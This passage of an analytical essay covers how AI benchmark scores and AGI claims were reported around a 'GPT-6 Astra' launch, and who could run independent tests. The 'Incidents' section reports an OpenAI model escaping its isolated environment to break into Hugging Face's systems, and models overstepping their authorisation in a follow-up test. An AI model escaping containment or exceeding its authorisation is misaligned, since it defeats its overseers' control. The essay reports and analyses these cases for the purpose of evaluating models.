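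The higher number spread further. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) said the score had risen from 0.51% half a year earlier to 99.9%, far above a human average of 48%, and that OpenAI saw this as landmark evidence of the AGI era. Astra did not exist half a year earlier, so the low score must come from an older model, and ARC Prize tested older models in the Standard harness. The 48% matches OpenAI's estimate for people on the public games, but Astra played the semi-private ones.

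Specialist reporters made similar mistakes. Constantin (2026) acknowledged in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that The Next Web's own launch coverage had compared Astra's results with GPT-5.6 Sol's even though they came from different harnesses.

The human score also fell from 100% to 48% between the two rounds of coverage, although the people and their results had not changed. Using the same convention on both dates gives a less dramatic story:

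| Comparison | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | AI 0.26%, people 100% | AI 99.9%, people 48% |
| Standard harness and average tester | AI 0.26%, people 48% | AI 62.7%, people 48% |

The second row is still imperfect because the human estimate comes from the public games. ARC Prize also changed its formula in between, which it says added about half a percentage point to scores. Neither problem changes the main result. The best models went from far below the average tester to somewhat above in under six months, which is remarkable progress. But benchmark scores have no natural unit, so this does not mean Astra is 240 times as intelligent as GPT-5.4.

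September's result also did not prove that scaling was enough. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型* that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. But OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning, and the change of harness alone accounted for 37 points. The claims that scaling had failed and that AGI had arrived relied on low and high scores, respectively, on the same benchmark.

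### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400.

Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the group of people behind the percentile. The figure of about 90% fitted data from the February sitting in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are easier to beat than the usual candidates. Martínez then compared the same score with other groups:

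| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90 | not given |
| July candidates | below 69 | about 48 |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62 | about 42 |
| People who passed | about 48 | about 15 |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 score, 298, and differs only in the group of people it is compared with. Martínez also reproduced the score on the multiple-choice part but questioned how OpenAI's collaborators had graded the essays.

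The corrected figures were still impressive for 2023, since GPT-4 did about as well as a typical person who passed. But "top 10%" suggested that it was a better lawyer than most, and it did worse on the essays, the half of the exam closer to a lawyer's daily work. The problem Chollet raised about chess also applies here. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things it doesn't test, such as remembering what a client said last week, but nobody could assume this of GPT-4.

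### "The AGI era"

Greg Brockman's claim about AGI became firmer as it spread. *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026) was recorded before the launch. According to 卜, Brockman said in the interview that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added of his own view, "I do think we're there".

At the press briefing on 3 September, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to the remarks Siegler reproduces. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Franzen (2026) used as a headline. Franzen's text was more careful, saying that OpenAI thought the model "likely" marked the onset of AGI. By that evening, Constantin (2026) had published a report without the qualifications in its headline, *OpenAI rolls out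 GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that Brockman had made a historical claim, not reported a measurement. The smartphone era, for comparison, began before phones had most of today's features, and people could date its beginning only later. Bauschard's reading is fair, but it means that no result available in September could have proved Brockman wrong.

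OpenAI could have made a more testable claim by using its Charter's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. But it reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The near-perfect score OpenAI emphasised came from simple games, which are closer to Chollet's definition than to OpenAI's.

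### Jensen Huang's declaration

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported the claim for Fox Business. Huang praised Astra for training on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and said that another 400,000 were coming. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang deleted an earlier version of the post that gave the number as 300,000.

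Huang had also said in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI was already here, defining it as AI that could create a company worth $1 billion. His September post did not mention that test. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory create such a company, but that "it's a hypothetical" until someone builds one with an AI model. Between the two announcements, Huang told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026).

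Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim. Huang did, since Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, mostly from demand for AI. This doesn't make the claim false, but readers have little reason to give it weight, because Huang has a stake in it and named no test.

### The replies

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a real advance and its ARC-AGI result "great and impressive", but not proof of AGI. He wanted to know how robust the ability was, and expected Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had been able to try the model before its release. Marcus has an interest too, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he took the compact notation in Astra's notes as vindication.

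ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had been more willing to draw a conclusion from its test earlier in the year, when it released its data on human players and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

If passing a benchmark is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, a low score proves that a model is not AGI, while a high score does not prove that it is. Similarly, drivers need to be able to read road signs, but that ability alone doesn't make them good drivers. This reasoning only holds if the low score reflects the model's ability, however, and memory settings turned out to account for a large part of later models' failures.

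The AGI Society replied a week after the launch that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It did not offer a verdict, because "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The public heard two confident statements from people who sell AI models or chips, and three replies that were more cautious and harder to fit into a headline.

### What people infer from a result

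Two sets of experiments help explain why both kinds of ARC-AGI-3 headline were persuasive. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested whether people judge machines as they judge other people. Participants in their laboratory experiments took an AI system's failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that it was bad in general, and success on a task that humans find hard as strong evidence that it was good in general.

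These inferences are sensible when applied to people, since someone who can't add 7 and 5 is unlikely to solve an equation. But an AI model's abilities don't come in the same order. March's headlines described AI failing at games that ordinary people can finish, and the bar exam result showed AI succeeding on a test that law graduates find hard. Both would encourage the error that Dreyfuss and Raux describe.

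In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed participants whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked them to predict whether it would get another one right. The researchers collected about 19,000 predictions across 79 tasks from two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-bench. The predictions followed consistent patterns but often did not match what the models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had made them overconfident.

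Both studies used individual tasks or answers, so they are only indirect evidence about headlines. A direct test would randomly assign readers to see the Astra story with the 99.9% score, with the 62.7% score, or with both scores and an explanation of the harness. Each reader would then predict whether Astra could do 20 everyday tasks, and the researchers would check the predictions by running the model. If readers who saw only 99.9% predicted too much success and those who saw the explanation were accurate, the missing conditions would explain the error. If all three groups were equally wrong, better reporting of conditions would not help much.

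### Why polls don't answer this question

Many surveys measure how people feel about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

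These figures measure attitudes toward AI, not knowledge of its abilities. Suppose one person follows the news from mathematics and worries that AI will soon outthink us. Another has seen only a chatbot that makes mistakes, and resents finding it in every app. Both may tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, although their beliefs about its abilities are nearly opposite. A rise from 64% to 74% would therefore not show whether the public had become better or worse informed about AI.

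Questions about expectations come closer to measuring what the public knows about AI progress. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, helped run a survey of groups ranging from members of the public to AI researchers. Roytburg reports that most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. But these forecasts can't be checked yet. To measure knowledge, researchers would have to ask people whether the best available model can do a specific task today.

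### Forecasts of AGI

News stories often quote forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A forecast needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived, so each forecasting question includes a definition of it.

Metaculus, a website where people make predictions about future events, has a well-known question on when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. To count, a single system must be able to do four things:

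- pass as human in a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when given suitable robotic equipment
- score at least 75% in every subject of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and at least 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt

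Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 does not count towards any of these tests. The two written tests date from 2020 and 2021, and researchers have since built harder ones. The conversation test comes from Turing, and the Ferrari task is similar to Wozniak's coffee test but harder.

Because the system has to meet all four conditions, the forecast date depends mainly on the slowest one. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to meet the conversation, exam and programming conditions by 2027 but to assemble the Ferrari only in 2033. Her forecast for AGI is 2033. If she sees a new robot and changes the Ferrari date to 2029, her AGI date also becomes four years earlier, although her view of models' reasoning hasn't changed. If the question had asked for computer use instead of robotics, she might have said 2027 from the start. Someone who read only a headline saying that experts now expect AGI four years sooner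 would not learn that the change came from robotics.

Other tests set different thresholds. Marcus wrote on the day of Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. He is a sceptic with a stake in the bet, so he may be a strict judge. Bauschard describes a harder test, proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 can develop general relativity. Forecasters who agree completely about the future of AI could still give very different dates for these questions.

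### Personal use

For many people, the most convincing evidence of AI progress is their own experience of using a model. In the interview summarised by 卜, Brockman said that about a third of the US population uses ChatGPT every week.

People who try a model can find that it is unreliable on ordinary tasks with vague goals, which benchmark scores tend not to show. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Ben Goertzel, who chose the term AGI for the title of his book, told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did only what he could have done himself, though faster.

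But a few attempts are a very small sample. If a model succeeds at 90% of a person's tasks, someone who tries five of them has a 59% chance of seeing no failure. If it succeeds at 99%, the chance is 95%. Someone who sees five successes in a row can't tell whether the model fails once in ten tasks or once in a hundred, a difference that matters a great deal to a business.

Personal impressions also go out of date. Halperin was using the model that Astra had just replaced, and OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use benchmark, compared with 75 for its predecessor. In another interview, reported in 张's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman：AI已能生成新知识*, Brockman complained that many early users still judge ChatGPT by what it could do when they first tried it. He also conceded that people who use a chatbot like a search engine may not notice when the model gets smarter. A benchmark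 with harder questions is better at detecting such gains.

### Solved problems

A solution to a famous open problem avoids some of the weaknesses of both tests and anecdotes. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, its model could not have memorised a published solution, because none existed. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to trust a judge or choose a human baseline. The problem had been famous for decades, so OpenAI could not have designed it to favour its own model.

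Such a result shows what AI can do at its best, but little about how it usually performs. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Few users will have such resources, and the model that led the work was not the one on sale. Companies also have more reason to announce successes than failures. If a company announces five solved problems, the public needs to know whether its model attempted ten or 10,000. A benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so its score includes the failures.

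Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Brockman called the proof a milestone in AI's ability to produce new knowledge, and suggested that curing diseases was now more achievable. The proof is strong evidence for that milestone, but curing diseases also depends on experiments with patients, which checking proofs cannot replace.

### Incidents

Accidents can reveal abilities and habits that nobody thought to test. Before Astra's release, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman acknowledged that the isolated environment meant to contain the model had been flawed, and said the model had found a creative way out. The incident was evidence of skill at hacking and of a tendency to go beyond the task, which a test of skill alone would not have shown.

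OpenAI then turned the incident into a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its authorisation. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

The test measures how often a model oversteps, which a single incident can't show. But a rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of trials. If a model behaves well in all of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate it would overstep 30,000 times in a million such tasks. Rare failures may appear only after release, when many more people use the model. But the number of known incidents is a poor measure of progress, because it also depends on how many people use AI, what they let it do, and whether companies disclose what went wrong.

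### Money

Economic data can show whether AI's abilities make a difference outside tests, but other things affect the data too. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15% while Nvidia's fell 2%. Luria thought investors were responding to OpenAI's return to the lead, which concerns competition between companies as much as the technology.

Halperin considers long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) a cleaner signal than share prices. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow more. Both effects push rates up. As a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors believed AI would soon raise growth to 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%.

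Real interest rates were far from that level in September, and Astra's release barely moved them. They had risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to data-centre construction. He also cites a paper by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin thinks this suggests that investors had expected more from the models.

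Fear of AI could also push yields down, because worried investors may buy government bonds for safety. Bond prices reflect what investors believe, and investors read the same news as everyone else. If they underestimate AI, interest rates will reflect that mistake. But bond traders have a reason to be careful, because they can lose money if they misjudge AI's effect on growth, while an executive who declares AGI too early loses very little.

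## Who could run tests that developers do not control?

A benchmark score is better evidence when the company being scored did not write the test, run it or decide whether to publish the result. Universities, nonprofits, commercial leaderboards and governments can all run tests that meet at least some of these conditions. None of them is completely independent of developers, because someone has to pay for the test and the developer has to let the tester use the model.

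### Who pays and who holds the questions

| Tester | Who pays | Who holds the items | Access to models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Public and private grants | Usually everyone, because researchers publish them | Ordinary paid access, or open models | Contamination, and little money for upkeep |
| Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and Epoch AI | Donors, and sometimes developers | The evaluator, and sometimes its sponsor | Sometimes includes unreleased models | Developers can refuse access |
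| Prize foundations, such as ARC Prize | Donors and sponsors | The foundation | Mostly ordinary paid access | Items can leak through developers' servers |
| Commercial leaderboards | Investors and customers | The company, or the site's users | Paid access, and sometimes unreleased models | Customers may include the companies it ranks |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, sometimes as classified material | Mostly agreements with developers | Changing political priorities, and results the public can't see |
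| Testers acting under a law | Developers or taxpayers | A regulator or an auditor | Whatever the law compels | Vague standards, and auditors who depend on the companies they check |

University researchers have few commercial ties but the least access to models. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) had support from the US National Science Foundation and several private foundations. The researchers wanted to measure how much luck in training affects a model's answers, which requires several copies of one model, each trained from a different random starting point. The only suitable public set they knew of had models with at most 410 million parameters, far smaller than any frontier model.

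A tester can give a model an exam just by sending it questions, but may need its private reasoning or training data to find out whether it had seen similar questions before or was holding back. Outside evaluators usually get limited access, little technical information and little time. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from wider access, but ARC Prize's experience supports its argument. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini was familiar with the ARC-AGI colour code only because it could read the model's reasoning.

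*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, and concludes that transparency alone is not enough. Financial auditors usually handle the same problem by examining a company's confidential records and publishing only an opinion. Someone auditing an AI developer could likewise search its training data for copies of test items and report only how many there were. Outsiders now have to guess at the extent of this contamination.

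### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Secret test items are hard to train on, but outsiders can't check whether the items have wrong answers, favor one company's models, or resemble training data that the tester has sold.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines companies that both sell training data and rank models. Its main example is Scale AI, which keeps its prompts secret and has experts judge the answers. Scale AI ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere, which were also its customers. Bansal and Maini report seeing no sign of favouritism in these rankings. They argue, however, that a tester in this position has a financial reason to favour its clients, and that its rankings could be biased even if everyone acted honestly.

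To test the second claim, Bansal and Maini simulated two data companies. GPT-4o played the experts at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the experts at the other. The two models had almost the same Chatbot Arena rating, so neither company had clearly better experts. Each model wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both copies respond to 805 new prompts. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had responded better.

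| Judge | Preferred the copy trained by GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

When converted to Arena-style ratings, GPT-4o's verdicts put the model it had taught 7 points ahead, while Claude's put the same model 81 points behind. The judges tended to give higher ratings to responses in the style they had taught, even though nobody had leaked a question or tried to cheat.

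The gap between the judges is much too large to be chance, but the experiment can't show which of them was biased. If neutral readers would also have chosen Claude's copy 61% of the time, only GPT-4o was biased. Both judges made 803 choices between the same two copies, so each necessarily gave its own copy 93 more votes than the other judge did. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but these percentages differ only because the formula divides 93 by different totals. This rules out their suggestion that the difference may reflect how the two models judge. The experiment also used AI models in place of human experts, who may be more or less attached to their own style than the models are.

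Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers, and that separate organisations provide training data and evaluations. A test that a program can score, such as ARC-AGI-3, avoids biased judges, though its designers still choose which abilities to test.

### Protected items with open procedures

Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the current questions secret while making almost everything else about the test public. They describe how a benchmark's validity, in their sense of how well it separates the best systems, changes from one period to the next:

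B(next) = (1 − δ) × B(now) + A

A test loses a share of its validity in each period as models improve and questions become familiar, while new questions add validity. Publishing the questions makes this loss faster. Openness about procedures and independence from developers make the test's managers more accountable, which increases the validity that new questions add.

Suppose a benchmark starts with a validity of 100. If its makers publish the questions and never replace them, it might lose half its validity each year and fall to 25 after two years. If an institute keeps the questions secret, it might lose only 20% a year, and new questions worth 20 points a year would keep its validity at 100. A secretive company's test might also lose 20% a year, but the company might add only 5 points a year because nobody can see how little it is doing. Validity would then fall to 73 after two years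 and eventually settle at 25 (5 divided by 0.2), although outsiders could not at first tell the company's test from the institute's.

Esposito and Zhang want testers to publish who governs the test, how they choose question writers and produce questions, how they check for contamination and when they retire old items. They think a company that cites a benchmark score to show that it complies with a regulation should also disclose when the test was last updated and how difficult its questions are. To pay for good tests, they want governments to fund institutes similar to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and to protect them by law from the companies whose systems they test. They also propose a "benchmark observatory" to track scores, contamination and question difficulty over many years.

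The proposal is sensible, but the equation doesn't prove that it would work, because Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of every effect. One of those assumptions is doubtful, because a detailed account of how a test's questions are made could help developers generate millions of similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says developers could use such questions to get round a private test set. An institute would therefore have to be open about its checks without explaining in detail how it makes its questions. It could also release each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders could check past scores for errors, though a year or two late.

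### Weighting the items when developers respond

An independent institute would still have to decide how much each item counts. Most benchmarks count them all equally. Haupt and colleagues ask which weights would be best for society if a developer trains for whatever the score rewards. They adapt a principal–agent model from economics, in which one party, here the test designer, sets a reward and another, the developer, decides how to work for it.

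The model starts with the scores on the individual items:

y = Aa + ε

The list a contains the developer's efforts, such as additional pretraining or training on example answers. The matrix A gives the effect of each kind of effort on each item, y is the list of item scores, and ε is random error. (This A is unrelated to the one in Esposito and Zhang's equation.) The designer publishes a list of weights, v, and the total score is v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + ….

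Effort costs money, and each additional unit costs more than the last. The developer also dislikes risk, since an expensive training run may not raise the score. The number r measures the strength of this dislike, and the matrix Σ describes the size of the random errors. The developer increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected score. The expected item scores are Mv, where the matrix M combines the effect of each kind of effort with its cost. Each entry in M is the increase in one item's expected score when the weight on that item or another rises by one unit.

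Society values improvements on the items according to a list w. The designer wants the largest social value after subtracting the cost of the effort and of the risk the developer bears. The best weights are:

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

If no kind of effort affects more than one item, and the random errors are unrelated, each item has its own simple formula:

v = w × x / (x + rs)

Here x is how much the item's score rises for each unit of weight, and s is the variance of its score. An item's weight should be close to its full social value if its score is easy to improve and precise, and much lower if its score is hard to improve and noisy.

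An invented benchmark has two items, a written exam and an unfamiliar game that tests learning. Society values progress in learning twice as much as progress in what the exam tests, but learning is harder to improve and the game's scores are noisier. Let r be 1.

| | Exam | Learning game |
|---|---|---|
| Social value (w) | 1 | 2 |
| Improvability (x) | 4 | 1 |
| Variance (s) | 1 | 3 |
| Best weight (v) | 1 × 4/5 = 0.8 | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 |

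The game should count for less than the exam, even though society cares more about what the game measures. Society's net gain from each item is wxv − ½(x + rs)v². This is 1.6 for the exam and 0.5 for the game, or 2.1 in total. With equal weights, the total is at most 2.0. If the designer used the social values 1 and 2 as weights, the total would be −2.5, because the developer would bear a very large risk from a noisy score.

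In this example, reducing the noise helps more than finding the best weights. If the designer used more games and reduced the variance from 3 to 1, the game's best weight would rise to 1 and its net gain would rise from 0.5 to 1. That increase is five times the benefit of replacing equal weights with the best ones. More games would reduce only the noise that comes from the test itself, not the luck in a training run.

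The best weights also depend on whether practice for one item helps with the other. Suppose each extra unit of weight on the exam also raises the game score by 1, and vice versa. The full formula then gives the exam a weight of about 1.1 and the game 0.47. If exam training makes models better learners, rewarding exams is a reasonable way to promote learning. Chollet's argument about chess implies that this effect may be small for machines. If so, a designer who wants general intelligence has to test learning directly.

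Haupt and colleagues also estimated social value, improvability and noise for questions from several well-known benchmarks. They based social value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. In one sample, each of the 52 mathematics questions had a lower social value than at least one general-knowledge question. For half of the questions studied, training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance. Questions for which pretraining was the cheapest method typically cost 29 times as much to improve, so weighting all questions equally would encourage developers to neglect them.

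These results come from small models, with four billion parameters for the cost estimates and 410 million for the noise results. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' preferences also leave out those of consumers, students and scientists. A proof about the equations of fluid flow would count for little if it were judged by the workers' preferences.

The theory has larger gaps. It treats a higher item score as a real improvement, so it cannot account for contamination. It also covers only one test at one time. Real developers choose which tests to report, as Meta's private entries on LMArena illustrate, and real tests saturate. The basic version has only one developer. An extension with two competing developers keeps the same form of equation but halves the social value, because both put in effort and society uses only the winner's model. If the prize for first place is large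 enough, the equation gives noisy items extra weight, which discourages the developers from putting too much effort into the race.

### Legal powers to test

Governments, unlike nonprofits, can compel developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far more than any test costs.

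A code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act calls for giving outside testers "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. A company could meet a loose reading by giving testers the finished product for a few days.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies more on developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Two of the report's contributors have since joined frontier developers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Testers may find it harder to be strict with companies that could be their next employers, though these moves do not discredit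 the contributors' work.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. The other two parts of the outline would limit how quickly AI can take over its own development and let the government slow frontier work. Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

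Evaluators embedded in a company could also make its public benchmark scores more informative by publishing a list of the tests it had run, without the scores. Customers could then tell a hidden result from a test the company had never run. Amodei's proposals concern risk, but such a list could easily include general tests.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised an earlier version of the plan, in which Amodei compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank regulation. Karpf objected that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that the AI industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. The November outline partly meets this objection by writing the evaluators into law. But it is still a proposal, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was received coldly outside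 Anthropic.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October raised the question of how freely a developer's staff can talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

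According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that its communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

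OpenAI disputes this account. It said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also responded to the letter in an internal memo.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But an evaluator learns a great deal from talking to employees, who may say less if they are unsure what is allowed. Written rules on what staff can tell an evaluator, agreed before an investigation starts, would protect both sides. The same rules would matter for a test of general intelligence,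 because a developer's staff know best which harness the developer used and what was in the training data.

### Should governments test for general intelligence?

Most official testing concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The industry's own guidance has the same focus. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, explicitly excludes evaluations of general performance from its report on outside assessments. All five parts of Amodei's outline are also about risk.

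Governments have good reasons to prioritize testing for danger over testing for AGI. A missed weakness in a model's safeguards could lead to deaths, while a wrong answer about whether the model counts as AGI would mostly cause confusion. Security agencies also know things about weapons that nonprofits don't. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the science too young for independent evaluators to certify that a system is safe, though it thinks their tests encourage developers to make more effort. An official certificate of AGI would be even harder to justify, because experts don't agree on what AGI means.

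The case for public funding is stronger if the tests measure general abilities without declaring that any system is AGI. Tests for dangerous abilities cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. A model that learns unfamiliar tasks quickly may soon acquire abilities that these tests do not cover, so a good test of learning could give an early warning. This is plausible, but researchers have not yet shown that such a test predicts new dangers better than existing benchmarks do.

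Governments also need information about AI's abilities for ordinary policy. An education ministry deciding what to teach, or a labour ministry planning for unemployment, would learn more from a profile of what AI can and can't do than from a test of whether it can help make a virus. Both ministries have to rely largely on benchmarks that developers or their suppliers helped create.

General tests would also be easier to publish. Detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker, but scores for attention or memory would be of little use. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* calls on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body at NIST, to publish some evaluations of frontier models alongside its classified work. CAISI could keep the questions secret and publish the results, the harness and the human baseline, much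 as Esposito and Zhang propose.

One objection is that a public test would help developers improve their models, and taxpayers might not want to pay for faster AI progress. Keeping the questions secret reduces this effect, but a published score still shows a company where to work harder. Another objection is that an official test could give one definition of intelligence more authority than the evidence supports. Publishing a separate score for each ability, with no total or pass mark, would reduce that risk.

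The human baseline may be the most useful thing for governments to fund, since few benchmark makers can afford it. At ARC Prize's rates, testing 1,000 adults on all ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues would cost about $1.15 million. Governments already do similar work through the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests representative samples of adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Every country could use the baseline, so each government has some reason to wait for another to pay. Sharing the cost through a body such as the OECD would be one way around that.
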